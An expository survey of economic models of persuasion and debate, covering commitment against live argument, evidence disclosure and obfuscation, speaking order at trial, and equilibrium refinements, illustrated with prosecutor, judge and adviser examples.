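The prosecutor in this alternative game must still choose his investigation before he knows the state. Titova and Zhang ask when a speaker who already knows the state can use evidence alone to do as well as a committed one. In their model, the audience chooses from a finite list of actions, and the speaker prefers higher actions whatever the state. He can make any statement of the form "the state is one of these", as long as the true state is among them.

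They find that he can match the commitment payoff if and only if some optimal committed rule leads to an outcome with two properties:

1. The outcome is deterministic, so the audience takes a single action for certain in each state.
2. In every state, the speaker gets at least as much as he would by proving that state. (If the audience would then be indifferent between actions, the comparison is with the one he likes least.)

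The original prosecutor's rule has the second property but not the first, because an innocent defendant is sometimes convicted and sometimes acquitted. This is the prosecutor's only optimal rule, so he cannot reach 0.6 by disclosing evidence alone.

The answer changes if guilt comes in degrees. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, supposes that a defendant's guilt is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent and that the judge wants to convict those who are at least 70 percent guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants, as before. The prosecutor knows the exact degree of guilt. Whenever it is at least 40 percent, he proves only that it is at least 40 percent. Half of the defendants in this range are at least 70 percent guilty, so the judge is willing to convict, and she convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

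The prosecutor has no reason to depart from this plan. When guilt is above 40 percent, he already gets his conviction. When it is below, he cannot truthfully claim that it is above 40 percent, and the judge is suspicious of any unexpected statement. The plan convicts three in seven of the defendants she would rather acquit, those between 40 and 70 percent guilty. The original rule convicted the same proportion, but selected them by chance instead of by degree of guilt.

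Titova and Zhang show that this always works when the audience has two actions, the state varies continuously, and no single state has positive probability. With two actions and finitely many states, the speaker can come as close to the commitment payoff as he likes if each state is sufficiently unlikely. They also consider a version in which chance determines which true statements are available. Suppose that every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones own a grey coat, and that the prosecutor can prove ownership. The randomising is then done before he speaks, and he cannot change the result. If he shows the judge the coat whenever there is one and says nothing about guilt, the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants.

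With more than two actions, the second property can fail. The accuser with no opponent, for example, needs 60 percent of citizens to support her, when states and types are spread evenly. Her best rule reveals only whether the state is above 0.2, and she wins with probability 0.8. She can do the same with evidence by proving that the state is above 0.2 whenever it is. Now suppose that winning is worth 1 to her, and that winning with at least 90 percent support is worth 1.1. Under commitment, the same rule is best, with an expected payoff of 0.8. If she separated out the states above 0.8, which average 0.9, she would lose the high states that make the lower ones persuasive, and she could get only 0.62. But with evidence, when she knows that the state is above 0.9, she will prove it and get 1.1 instead of 1. When she proves only that the state is above 0.2, citizens will then infer that it is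 not above 0.9, and fewer than 60 percent will support her.

If she values every additional supporter, even slightly, unravelling is complete. She reveals everything and gets 60 percent support only when the state is at least 0.6, which has probability 0.4. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume payoffs of this kind, which strictly increase with support. Good evidence would therefore be a poor substitute for commitment in their setting, because an informed accuser arguing alone would have to disclose the state, while a committed one could choose how much to disclose.

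Even where disclosing evidence can match the payoff from commitment, it might not, because the game can have more than one equilibrium. In another equilibrium of the example with degrees of guilt, the judge is suspicious of every vague statement and convicts only defendants who are at least 70 percent guilty, so the prosecutor's payoff is 0.3. Titova identifies this as the prosecutor's worst equilibrium and the one that matches commitment as his best.

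### Commitment and the value of randomising

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) compares commitment with cheap talk when there are finitely many states and actions and the speaker's preferences may depend on the state. Its main result is that, for all but a negligible set of preferences, a speaker gains from commitment if and only if a committed speaker would gain from randomising.

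One half of the argument starts with a best committed rule that never randomises, so that it assigns one message to each state. The audience will then typically have a strict preference for the action it takes after each message. Suppose that in some state the speaker would rather have the action that follows a different message. He could amend his rule to send that other message occasionally in that state. A small change cannot overturn a strict preference, so the audience would still take the same actions and he would be better off. But then the original rule was not the best one. So under the best rule he never wants to switch messages, and he would follow it even if nothing bound him to it.

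The prosecutor example fits this result. His best rule is randomised, and he gets 0.6 with commitment and 0 without it. If randomised tests were banned, he would still benefit from commitment, because he would choose a test that always revealed the truth and get 0.3 instead of 0. Kamenica and Lin also construct cases in which commitment is very valuable and randomising is worth almost nothing, and others in which the reverse is true.

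The result applies, for example, to a school that grades its students. Here a grading policy is fair if students who are alike in everything relevant get the same grade. If a fair policy is best for the school, teachers can grade at their own discretion and employers will learn as much as they would under a binding policy. So a school that gains from announcing a binding policy must prefer to give different grades to some students who are alike in everything relevant.

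Commitment doesn't help the speaker in at least a quarter of cases when the audience has two actions and every combination of preferences is equally likely. This share approaches a quarter as the number of states grows. With three actions, the corresponding figure is 1 in 27.

The result depends on having finitely many states. When guilt varies continuously, the prosecutor's best rule is to say whether it is above 40 percent, which involves no randomising. Under cheap talk, however, he would say that every defendant's guilt was above 40 percent, and the judge would acquit them all. Commitment is therefore valuable even though randomising is not. With finitely many degrees of guilt, the cut-off would usually fall within one of them, and he would have to randomise by recommending conviction for only some defendants of that degree. In the continuous case, that borderline group has probability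 zero, but the judge is still exactly indifferent when she convicts, so the step in the proof that relies on her strict preference no longer holds.

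## Live argument: choosing what to say after the facts are known

A speaker argues live if she chooses her words after learning the facts and after hearing whatever her opponent has said so far. The informed prosecutor who could only talk, or only show proof, was arguing live, but he had no opponent to answer him. An opponent who also knows the facts can bring out a truth that a lone speaker would hide. But the freedom to choose a reply late can hurt the side that has it.

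### Late choice and invention

"Improvising" in a debate can mean choosing late among arguments that everyone knew were possible, as when a lawyer waits for the other side's witness before deciding which of two documents to produce. It can also mean coming up with an argument that nobody had foreseen. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's debaters can do neither. Most game-theoretic models of live debate let debaters choose late but not invent new arguments.

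The players in these models start with a complete list of what could be true and what anyone could say, so they can be surprised only by something they thought unlikely. For example, *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020) analyses trials in which a litigant may not know which witnesses the other side has, but does know every witness who might exist and how likely each one is to be available.

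An invented argument is missing from the audience's list of possibilities, a condition economists call *unawareness*. This differs from giving the argument a probability of zero, which would mean that the audience had considered it and ruled it out. Economists model unawareness by giving each player a list of possibilities that may be incomplete and letting messages add to it. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have developed games of this kind and show that unravelling can fail in them.

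The dispute over the minister's payment shows this failure. Suppose the respondent produces a loan agreement, and the accuser asks a laboratory to date the ink. The result matches the agreement's stated date, so she keeps quiet. Citizens who know about such tests may wonder why she hasn't shown them a result, but those who have never heard of dating ink draw no conclusion from her silence. The respondent can change this by mentioning that such tests exist, even though doing so proves nothing about the agreement. In the models below, everyone is already aware of every possible argument.

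### Two informed speakers with no proof

Suppose the accuser and the respondent both know the state and want only to win. They can say anything but cannot prove any of it. States and citizens' types are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the accuser needs the support of 60 percent of citizens to win.

The parties have the same messages available and face the same citizens in every state, so they play the same contest in every state. When one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium of a given contest gives the accuser the same chance of winning, so her chance doesn't depend on the state. If she ever won, the average state across her wins would therefore be 1/2, the same as across all debates. But she wins only when citizens expect a state of at least 0.6, so that average would also have to be at least 0.6, and she therefore never wins.

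Speakers whose interests are less extreme can do better. In the earlier example, an adviser wants the minister to spend 0.1 more than the right amount. Suppose there is also a second adviser, who wants her to spend 0.1 less, and both know the right amount. The minister asks each of them to write it down without consulting the other, and if the figures agree, she spends that amount.

If the first adviser writes 0.6 and the second writes 0.5, the minister spends nothing. If the right amount was 0.5, the first adviser wanted 0.6, but exaggerating cut spending from 0.5 to 0. If the right amount was 0.6, the second adviser wanted 0.5, but understating the figure cut spending from 0.6 to 0. Neither gains by causing a disagreement, so both write the truth. The minister can find a spending level that serves as a suitable penalty for every pair of conflicting figures, although that level is not always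 zero.

The weak point is her motive for carrying out the penalty. She wants to spend the right amount, so she would spend nothing only if she believed that amount was zero. Bayes' rule allows this belief after a disagreement, because disagreements never occur in equilibrium, but zero is an odd conclusion to draw from the figures 0.5 and 0.6.

In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's 2001 model, two informed experts speak in turn, and nobody commits to anything in advance. One message from each is never enough to reveal the whole truth. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gains nothing by consulting the second. If their biases are opposed, she always gains, and another round for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. A live exchange of unproved claims can therefore work, but only if the speakers would dislike a sufficiently bad decision in either direction. The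 accuser and respondent don't meet this condition, because the accuser always wants a higher estimate and the respondent always wants a lower one.

### Rivals who can prove the facts

The result changes when the parties have evidence. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied informed parties who compete for a decision maker's favour and can withhold facts but not falsify them. Suppose the accuser and the respondent can each prove the exact state. The accuser wins if the state is at least 0.6, because she can prove it, and loses if it is lower, because the respondent can prove that, so her chance of winning is 0.4. With the same evidence and no opponent, she could have won with probability 0.8 by proving only that the state was above 0.2.

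This works even if the citizens aren't clever, because a misleading impression always hurts one of the parties, and that party can correct it. When only one party speaks, unravelling depends on an audience that is suspicious of silence.

But he can correct it only if he has the proof. Hyun Song Shin's 1994 model, summarised in Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001), relaxes this condition. Two parties dispute how much money one owes the other. Each receives, with some probability, signals showing whether the true amount is above or below certain figures. The parties then simultaneously disclose whichever signals they choose. In one equilibrium, each reports only the signals that help its case. A judge can no longer treat silence as an admission, because a silent party may have received no signals to disclose.

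The timing of disclosure can matter too. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, find that the whole truth can come out when informed parties disclose simultaneously, but generally not when they disclose in turn. They explain that a party who has heard the others' reports is harder to discipline because he knows which situation he is in, whereas a party who hasn't heard them has to choose something that works across all the reports the others might make. Timing doesn't matter for the accuser and respondent who can both prove the exact state, since either can secure the right result.

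### An audience that commits to a rule

In the models so far, the audience decides as it sees fit after hearing the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein instead let the audience fix in advance a rule that determines who wins after each possible exchange. The debaters argue live, knowing all the facts. This reverses Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, where only the debaters are bound.

Their example has five aspects, each of which favours either the accuser or the respondent. All 32 combinations count equally, and the side favoured by more aspects should win. Both debaters know all five aspects. A debater can prove that an aspect favours her, but she cannot make false claims or raise aspects that favour her opponent. There is time for only two arguments in total, so some mistakes are unavoidable. With time for three, the audience could avoid mistakes by asking the accuser to prove that three aspects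 favour her.

One option is to give both arguments to the accuser. If any two are enough for her to win, she wins wrongly in all ten combinations in which exactly two aspects favour her. A better rule requires both arguments to come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from 4 and 5. An accuser with at least three aspects in her favour must have two in one of these groups, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly only if the two aspects that favour her are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. Four mistakes is the fewest possible with one speaker.

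If each debater gives one argument and they speak at the same time, the minimum is five. (This counts a combination in which the wrong side wins half the time as half a mistake.) If the accuser speaks first and the respondent answers, the minimum falls to three, under this rule:

| The accuser argues | The respondent wins only if he answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
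| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour the accuser. If she argues 3, the respondent answers with 4 and wins. If she argues 2, he can answer only with 3 or 5, which both favour her, so she wins. The rule leads her to pick the argument he cannot answer, so the audience can infer something from her choice about aspects she never mentions. The three mistakes are that she wins when only 1 and 2 favour her, wins when only 3 and 4 do, and loses when 1, 3 and 5 do.

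The arguments are equally strong as evidence but not as replies. Suppose the accuser argues 1. If the respondent answers 3, he loses, even though each side has proved one aspect. By failing to answer 2, he has in effect admitted that aspect 2 favours her. The audience then knows that she has 1 and 2 and he has 3, so she has a majority unless both remaining aspects favour him. The probability that she deserves to win is 0.75. If he answers 2, that probability is only 0.2.

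By the same reasoning, 3 does not defeat 1 and 1 does not defeat 3, so whoever speaks first wins with either. Glazer and Rubinstein show that every optimal rule has a pair of arguments like this. They suspect that people already listen in roughly this way. They asked 58 students how to answer a report that one television channel was better on Tuesday, when reports for Wednesday and Thursday both favoured the other channel. About 69 percent chose Wednesday. A debater who skips Wednesday seems to concede that the opponent's channel was better that day too. Glazer and Rubinstein describe their surveys as preliminary, but the results at least make the theoretical point less strange. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* also argues that an apparent rhetorical fallacy may be consistent with an optimal rule.

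The audience can use the best rule without committing to it. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a game in which the audience hears both arguments and then decides freely. The rule in the table is still an equilibrium, because after each exchange the verdict it prescribes is also the one more likely to be correct. But there are other equilibria. In one, the accuser raises the lowest-numbered aspect that favours her. The respondent answers with the next higher-numbered aspect that favours him, or with his lowest-numbered one if there is none. The audience counts every skipped aspect as a concession and gives ties to the accuser. This equilibrium produces seven mistakes, compared with three under the rule in the table. In this example, commitment by the audience is therefore a way of choosing among equilibria.

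The number of mistakes also depends on what a debater may say without proving it. Suppose the accuser lists three aspects that she claims favour her, and the respondent wins only if he proves one of those claims false. She can give a list with no false claims exactly when she deserves to win, so this debate produces no mistakes and requires at most one proof. It works because the respondent can disprove a false claim, which he could not do in the debate with no evidence.

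Computer scientists have also taken up this kind of design problem. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers an uninformed decision maker who must hear two better-informed agents, each arguing for a different one of two possible decisions. Like Glazer and Rubinstein's work, it studies the rule for picking a winner and treats the arguments as the debaters' responses to that rule.

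### Having the last word at trial

In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model of a trial, nobody commits to a strategy in advance. Chance first determines the facts and the witnesses available to each side. One litigant then presents evidence, the other responds, and the judge gives a verdict. Witnesses are truthful, but a litigant can choose not to call them. The first side must call at least one witness, and the second may add witnesses, recall the first side's witnesses, or pass.

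An order of speaking can have several equilibria, so the paper sets a strict test for whether a litigant prefers one order to the other. Every equilibrium under the preferred order must be at least as good for the litigant as every equilibrium under the other, and in at least one of these comparisons it must be better. By this test, when both sides have access to the same witnesses, neither can prefer to speak first, and both may prefer to speak second.

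One of the paper's examples shows what a prosecutor can gain from the last word. With probabilities and characters supplied for illustration, it runs as follows:

| Facts | Probability | Evidence available to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0.15 | guard |
| Innocent | 0.30 | guard, driver |
| Innocent | 0.30 | driver |
| Guilty | 0.25 | guard, driver, film |

Only the film proves guilt. The judge knows this table but not which row applies, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If she always saw all the evidence, she would convict every guilty defendant and no innocent one, so the overall probability of conviction would be 0.25.

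Suppose the defendant presents first. In one equilibrium, a guilty defendant calls only the guard, and the prosecutor recalls the guard and leaves the film out. An innocent defendant calls everyone he can. When the judge hears only from the guard, the probability of guilt is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, so she convicts. The prosecutor gets a conviction with probability 0.40, because the innocent defendant who has only the guard now looks like the guilty one. The guilty defendant can't avoid conviction by calling the driver, because the prosecutor would then show the film.

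The prosecutor cannot do this if he has to present first. Suppose he called only the guard against a guilty defendant. An innocent defendant who has both the guard and the driver must have some response to the guard that gets him acquitted. The guilty defendant has those witnesses too, so he would respond the same way. The prosecutor must therefore open with the film, and the innocent defendant with only the guard goes free.

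The prosecutor with the last word gets innocent defendants convicted by grouping them with guilty ones, much as the committed prosecutor did with his investigation. But he can only group cases in ways that the available witnesses permit, and he must be willing to withhold the film when the time comes. If he were arguing alone and could prepare any investigation he liked, he would get a conviction with probability 0.5. Whenever the two sides share their witnesses, the game also has another equilibrium, in which the judge reaches the verdict she would have reached with all the evidence.

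D'Agostino and Seidmann suggest that a similar tactic helped Barack Obama in the second presidential debate of 2012. In a leaked recording, Mitt Romney had said that 47 percent of voters paid no income tax, and he had presumably prepared a response. Obama brought up the remark only in his closing remarks, when he no longer had to show that he could counter Romney's defence.

### When the freedom to reply does harm

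If the two sides have different witnesses, a litigant can do better by speaking first. Suppose a defendant is guilty only if he had both a motive and an opportunity. One witness can establish motive and another opportunity. Each side knows only its own witnesses. The probabilities below are again illustrative, but they satisfy the conditions in D'Agostino and Seidmann's example.

| Facts | Probability | Prosecutor has | Defendant has |
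|---|---|---|---|
| Motive only (innocent) | 0.50 | motive witness | motive witness |
| Opportunity only (innocent) | 0.10 | opportunity witness | opportunity witness |
| Both (guilty) | 0.24 | motive witness | both witnesses |
| Both (guilty) | 0.16 | opportunity witness | both witnesses |

If the prosecutor presents first, he calls his only witness. A guilty defendant then passes, because the other witness would complete the case against him. When the judge hears only about motive, the probability of guilt is 0.24/0.74, or about 0.32, and she acquits. When she hears only about opportunity, it is 0.16/0.26, or about 0.62, and she convicts. The overall probability of conviction is 0.26, which includes a 0.10 probability that the defendant had an opportunity but no motive.

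Suppose the defendant writes a binding plan before he knows which witnesses he will have, and shows it to the prosecutor and the judge. He promises to call the motive witness himself if he has that witness and the prosecutor calls the opportunity witness. This proves his guilt in the last row, but the judge was already convicting him there. When the judge hears only about opportunity, she can now be sure that there was no motive, so she acquits. The probability of conviction falls from 0.26 to 0.16.

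Without a binding plan, the judge cannot rely on the promise. If she acquitted every defendant when she heard evidence only about opportunity, a guilty defendant would not call his motive witness. She would anticipate this and go back to convicting. A guilty defendant's freedom to stay silent therefore harms an innocent one. Before he knows whether he will be guilty or innocent, the defendant would prefer to give up that freedom.

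Speaking first has the same effect here. A guilty defendant who must open the case doesn't know which witness the prosecutor has. He calls the motive witness, because the prosecutor is more likely to have that one too and be unable to add anything. If the prosecutor has the opportunity witness instead, the prosecutor calls her and proves guilt. A defendant who opens with the opportunity witness must therefore be innocent, and the probability of conviction is again 0.16. D'Agostino and Seidmann conclude that speaking first can act as a commitment device. In another of their examples, however, a litigant gains from binding himself to a reply but cannot get the same benefit by speaking first.

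In some debates, the binding plan makes no difference. D'Agostino and Seidmann describe a 2014 model by Chen and Olszewski in which each litigant privately receives up to two signals about the facts and can present only one. Before receiving them, the litigants commit in turn to a rule for choosing which signal to present when they have two. They prepare binding strategies, as the parties in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model do, but can only select from evidence they receive by chance. The equilibrium with commitment is also an equilibrium without it, so each litigant would be willing to follow his rule even if he could revise it after seeing his signals.

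### The same dispute with and without scripts

The trial examples show how committing a debater to a script in advance can matter. What he says in one state changes what the audience infers from the same words or silence in another. He takes this effect into account when he prepares a script, but ignores it when he argues live, because he already knows which state he is in.

The effect disappears if the audience is also bound to a rule. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's table, a respondent who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 loses, whatever the audience thinks he would have done in other cases. Each combination of aspects is then a separate contest, so binding the debaters as well would change nothing, because a debater's best script just lists the arguments he would have chosen live.

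When the audience is free to draw its own conclusions, the result depends on what the parties can prove and what the respondent can do to the accuser's message. The table gives the accuser's best chance of winning when she needs 60 percent support.

| How the parties argue | Accuser's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Live, and neither can prove anything | 0 |
| Live, and both can prove the exact state | 0.4 |
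| From scripts, and the respondent can only add information | 0.4 |
| From scripts, and the respondent can only blur information | 0 |

The two middle rows give the same result. An accuser with a script can reveal everything and win whenever the state is at least 0.6. She can't do better, because the respondent could reveal everything himself. When the parties are directly opposed and the respondent can add any fact, it hardly matters to the accuser whether the arguments are live or scripted. But live debaters must know the state and have proof of it, while scripted ones only need to be able to commission an investigation that would reveal it.

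With blurring, a respondent who has a script can commit to drowning out every message from the accuser, so she never wins. Suppose instead that he argues live, values every supporter, and decides whether to start an uproar only after the accuser has presented proof of the exact state. He would let through proof of low states and drown out the rest, so citizens would take an uproar as a sign that the state was high. As with silence, this unravels until the citizens learn the state, and the accuser wins with probability 0.4 instead of 0.

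## What subgame-perfect equilibrium requires when strategies are binding

A strategy binds a party only once the party has chosen it. Until then, the party can prepare any strategy, and it will consider how the other side and the audience are likely to respond. To predict what the parties will prepare, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player to make the best choice wherever they have one, including in situations that never arise because of earlier choices.

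### The choices an equilibrium has to cover

The debate contains three kinds of choice:

1. The accuser chooses her strategy φ_A at the start.
2. The respondent chooses his strategy φ_R after seeing φ_A. An equilibrium has to specify what he would choose after every φ_A, not only after the one she actually picks.
3. The audience decides whom to support after every message, for every pair of strategies the parties might have chosen.

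Because of the second item, the respondent's plan for the whole game gives a script for each strategy the accuser might prepare. This plan is his *reply rule*, r, and r(φ_A) is the script he prepares against φ_A. He must follow a script once he has prepared it, but the reply rule does not bind him to prepare it.

Let V_A(φ_A, φ_R) and V_R(φ_A, φ_R) be the parties' expected payoffs when each citizen supports the side he or she prefers after each message. If the accuser chooses φ_A*, equilibrium requires:

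V_R(φ_A, r(φ_A)) ≥ V_R(φ_A, φ_R) for every φ_A and every φ_R open to the respondent

V_A(φ_A*, r(φ_A*)) ≥ V_A(φ_A, r(φ_A)) for every φ_A

Under sequential disclosure, the scripts open to the respondent are those that add to φ_A. Under sequential obfuscation, they are those that blur it.

These payoffs are averages over all the states, and neither condition involves what a party would want in a particular state. The prosecutor with the 3/7 rule regrets every "innocent" message, but his regret is consistent with the equilibrium because he has no choice left to make.

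The parties also do not need to randomise between strategies. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that for any lottery over investigations, a single investigation leads to the same results.

### Why nobody has to guess what another player knows

A subgame, or self-contained part of the game, starts after each φ_A, when the respondent is about to choose a strategy. Another starts after each pair of strategies, when chance is about to draw the state.

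Subgame perfection does not restrict what players believe about each other's private information. It is enough here because, as Li and Norman point out, all the players have the same information about the state, so nobody has to infer what another player knows. Citizens in the debate model differ in how far they lean towards the respondent, but their leanings are independent of the state, and the parties care only about total support.

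*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) includes the same idea in its definition of equilibrium for one sender and one receiver. The receiver's beliefs must follow Bayes' rule after every experiment, including those the sender doesn't choose, so she learns nothing from the choice of experiment alone. A judge who sees a strangely weak investigation can't infer that the prosecutor has something to hide, because the prosecutor knows no more than the judge does.

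Some messages have probability zero under the parties' chosen strategies. Bayes' rule gives no posterior for such a message, because that would mean dividing by zero, and subgame perfection doesn't restrict how the audience responds to it. In live argument, an equilibrium can depend on this freedom, as in the example of the minister who would spend nothing if her two advisers' figures conflicted.

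With binding strategies, an unexpected message has no such influence, because no party can send one by surprise. To make such a message possible, a party would have to choose a different strategy, and the citizens would see that choice and could apply Bayes' rule to the message. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk therefore treat two pairs of strategies as having the same outcome if they produce the same messages with probability one. When there is a continuum of states, a party that reveals the exact state sends each message with probability zero, so this reasoning applies to sets of messages whose total probability is zero.

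### Threats by the audience, and ties

The audience isn't committed to anything either. Suppose the prosecutor has no opponent, and the judge announces that she will acquit everyone unless his investigation always uncovers the truth. If he believes her, he investigates fully and gets a conviction with probability 0.3. All her verdicts are then just, compared with 70 percent under the 3/7 rule. Each is doing the best they can given the other's plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. That is a weaker requirement than subgame perfection because plans don't have to be optimal in situations that never arise.

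It isn't subgame-perfect. Suppose the prosecutor ignores the announcement and picks a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and two in seven innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the test returns "guilty" for those 30 and for 20 of the innocent. A judge who hears "guilty" does better to convict, since she will be right 60 percent of the time, so she won't carry out her threat to acquit.

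Carrying out the threat leaves her no worse off only when the posterior is exactly 0.5, as it is after the message "guilty" under the 3/7 rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers, and point out that this ensures he has a best investigation. If she acquitted at 0.5, he would want a posterior slightly above it. A posterior of 0.51 would give him a conviction with probability 0.3/0.51, or about 0.588, and a posterior of 0.501 would give him about 0.599. He could always do better by moving a little closer to 0.5, so he would have no best choice and there would be no equilibrium.

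So in this example, equilibrium determines how the tie is broken. Lipnowski and colleagues compare cases like this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the second player accepts an offer of zero, even though refusing would leave them no worse off.

Ties can matter more when the audience is indifferent at many beliefs. In a variation by Lipnowski and colleagues, the prior probability of guilt is 0.25, and the judge can sentence a convicted defendant to life in prison or to death, which she considers equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence. Suppose his investigation leaves the judge with a belief in guilt of 0 or 0.5, with equal probability. If she breaks ties in his favour, he expects 0.5.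 If she breaks them against him, he expects −0.5, and he would do better to reveal nothing and get 0. Raising her belief above 0.5 wouldn't help, because she would still be indifferent between the two sentences. Every expected payoff from 0 to 0.5 is possible for the prosecutor in some equilibrium.

Lipnowski and colleagues also show that, with finitely many states and actions and a prior that rules out no state, the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. Conviction meets this condition in the original trial because it is the only best verdict whenever the posterior is above 0.5. Neither sentence meets it in the variation. With finitely many states and actions, the condition fails only for a negligible set of receiver preferences.

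Ties are even less of a problem in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's main model. A citizen is indifferent only if their type equals the expected state. When types are continuously distributed, such citizens are a negligible share of the population, whatever the message.

### A prosecutor who expects a reply

In Wu's courtroom example, the defence attorney wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. A prosecutor who expects the attorney to add information reveals everything himself. Working backwards from the last choice, with a prior of 0.3, shows what the prosecutor would lose by revealing less.

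**The judge.** She convicts if the posterior is above 0.5 and acquits if it is below. Assume for now that she acquits at 0.5.

**The attorney.** Suppose the prosecutor's investigation would leave the judge with a posterior of p, where p is above 0.5 but below 1. She will convict if the attorney adds nothing. He can instead commission a test that splits p into 0.5 and 1. The two beliefs must average to p, so if s is the probability of ending at 1:

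s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.5 = p, which gives s = 2p − 1

The judge convicts only when the belief is 1, so the probability of conviction falls from 1 to 2p − 1. The attorney can't reduce it further because an acquittal requires a belief of at most 0.5, no belief can exceed 1, and the average belief has to be p.

The test that wrongly incriminates two in seven innocent defendants illustrates this. Of the 50 defendants it labels "guilty", 30 are guilty, so p is 0.6. The attorney's test conclusively proves the guilt of 10 of those 30 and produces no result for anyone else. The judge convicts those 10. She cannot tell the remaining 20 guilty defendants from the 20 innocent ones, and she acquits all 40. The attorney benefits on average, even though his test proves ten of his own clients guilty. He will regret using it when it proves a particular client guilty, but by then he is bound by his script.

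**The prosecutor.** If his investigation leaves the judge with a belief of 0 or p, the belief p occurs with probability 0.3/p, because the average must be 0.3. After the attorney's reply, the overall probability of conviction is:

(0.3/p) × (2p − 1) = 0.6 − 0.3/p

| Posterior p after "guilty" | Probability of "guilty" | Convictions if the attorney adds nothing | Convictions after his best reply |
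|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without an opponent, the prosecutor wants p as close to 0.5 as possible. With this opponent, he wants p to be 1, which is full disclosure, and he gets a conviction with probability 0.3.

More complicated investigations don't help the prosecutor. If the judge ends up believing with probability q that the defendant is guilty, the probability of conviction is 0 when q is at most 0.5 and 2q − 1 when it is higher. This is less than q unless q is 0 or 1. Since q averages 0.3, the overall probability of conviction is at most 0.3, and it reaches 0.3 only if the judge always ends up certain.

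In this trial, the prosecutor reveals everything and the attorney adds nothing. The attorney still determines the result through the replies he would have made to a less informative investigation. Wu calls an equilibrium in which at most one party reveals anything a *silent equilibrium*.

For an equilibrium to exist, the judge now has to acquit at the tie that the attorney's reply creates, whereas she convicted at 0.5 when the prosecutor was alone. If she still convicted at 0.5, the attorney would have no best reply. He would split p into 1 and a belief just below 0.5, and he could always gain by moving the lower belief closer to 0.5.

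Li and Norman build this into their model by assuming that the decision maker breaks ties in favour of the last sender. Wu objects that a fixed tie-breaking rule can exclude interesting equilibria. In his example, a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that is bad with probability 1/3. It can enter alone, ally with either of two incumbents, or stay out. Each incumbent would rather ally with the firm than see it ally with the other incumbent or enter alone.

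After the first incumbent's investigation, the firm is either certain that the market is good or undecided, believing it is bad with probability 1/2. In the best equilibrium for the first incumbent, the undecided firm allies with him with probability 3/5 and with the second incumbent with probability 2/5, which is just enough to keep the second incumbent from adding information. The first incumbent's expected payoff is 14/3, compared with 3 if he had revealed everything. This equilibrium would not exist if the firm always favoured the same incumbent at a tie.

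### Choosing among outcomes the respondent will leave alone

In the trial, the prosecutor's problem reduces to choosing something the attorney won't want to change. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that every debate in their model can be solved in this way. An outcome μ, here a distribution of the citizens' expected states, is *unimprovable by disclosure* for the respondent if:

V_R(μ) ≥ V_R(μ′) for every feasible outcome μ′ that is more informative than μ

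An outcome μ is *unimprovable by disclosure* for the respondent if no more informative μ′ gives him a higher average payoff V_R, and *unimprovable by obfuscation* if no less informative μ′ does. The paper's Observation 1 is that an outcome is an equilibrium outcome of sequential disclosure if and only if it maximises V_A(μ) among the outcomes that are unimprovable by disclosure for the respondent. The same result holds for sequential obfuscation, with outcomes that are unimprovable by obfuscation.

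In the trial, the attorney would add information whenever the judge's belief was above 0.5 but below 1. An outcome is therefore unimprovable by disclosure exactly when her belief is always either 1 or at most 0.5. In these outcomes she convicts only when her belief is 1, and only guilty defendants can produce that belief, so the prosecutor's best choice is to reveal all of the guilty. If the attorney could blur information instead, he could merge every message into one, which would leave her belief at 0.3 and prevent every conviction. He would then leave an outcome unchanged only if it had no convictions.

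For the first direction of Observation 1, suppose μ is an equilibrium outcome under disclosure. If the respondent preferred a more informative outcome, he could have added the extra information to his reply, since the longer reply would also be allowed. So μ is unimprovable. If the accuser preferred some other unimprovable outcome, she could have produced it herself, and the respondent would have had no reason to change it. So μ is the best unimprovable outcome for her.

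Conversely, suppose μ is the accuser's best unimprovable outcome. She can produce it herself, and the respondent then gains nothing by adding to it. If she prepares something else, his best reply leads to another unimprovable outcome, which is no better for her. The same argument applies to obfuscation, with "blurring" in place of "adding".

If the respondent is indifferent between leaving an outcome alone and changing it, he might change it in a way that hurts the accuser. Li and Norman identify this as the only case that can produce more than one equilibrium outcome in their model, and show that it arises only for a negligible set of preferences.

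Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk credit the disclosure half of Observation 1 to Li and Norman, and the obfuscation half to Elliot Lipnowski, Laurent Mathevet and Dong Wei. In the latter group's 2020 model, attention takes effort, so the receiver may prefer a coarser version of what the sender tells her. She corresponds to the respondent who obfuscates.

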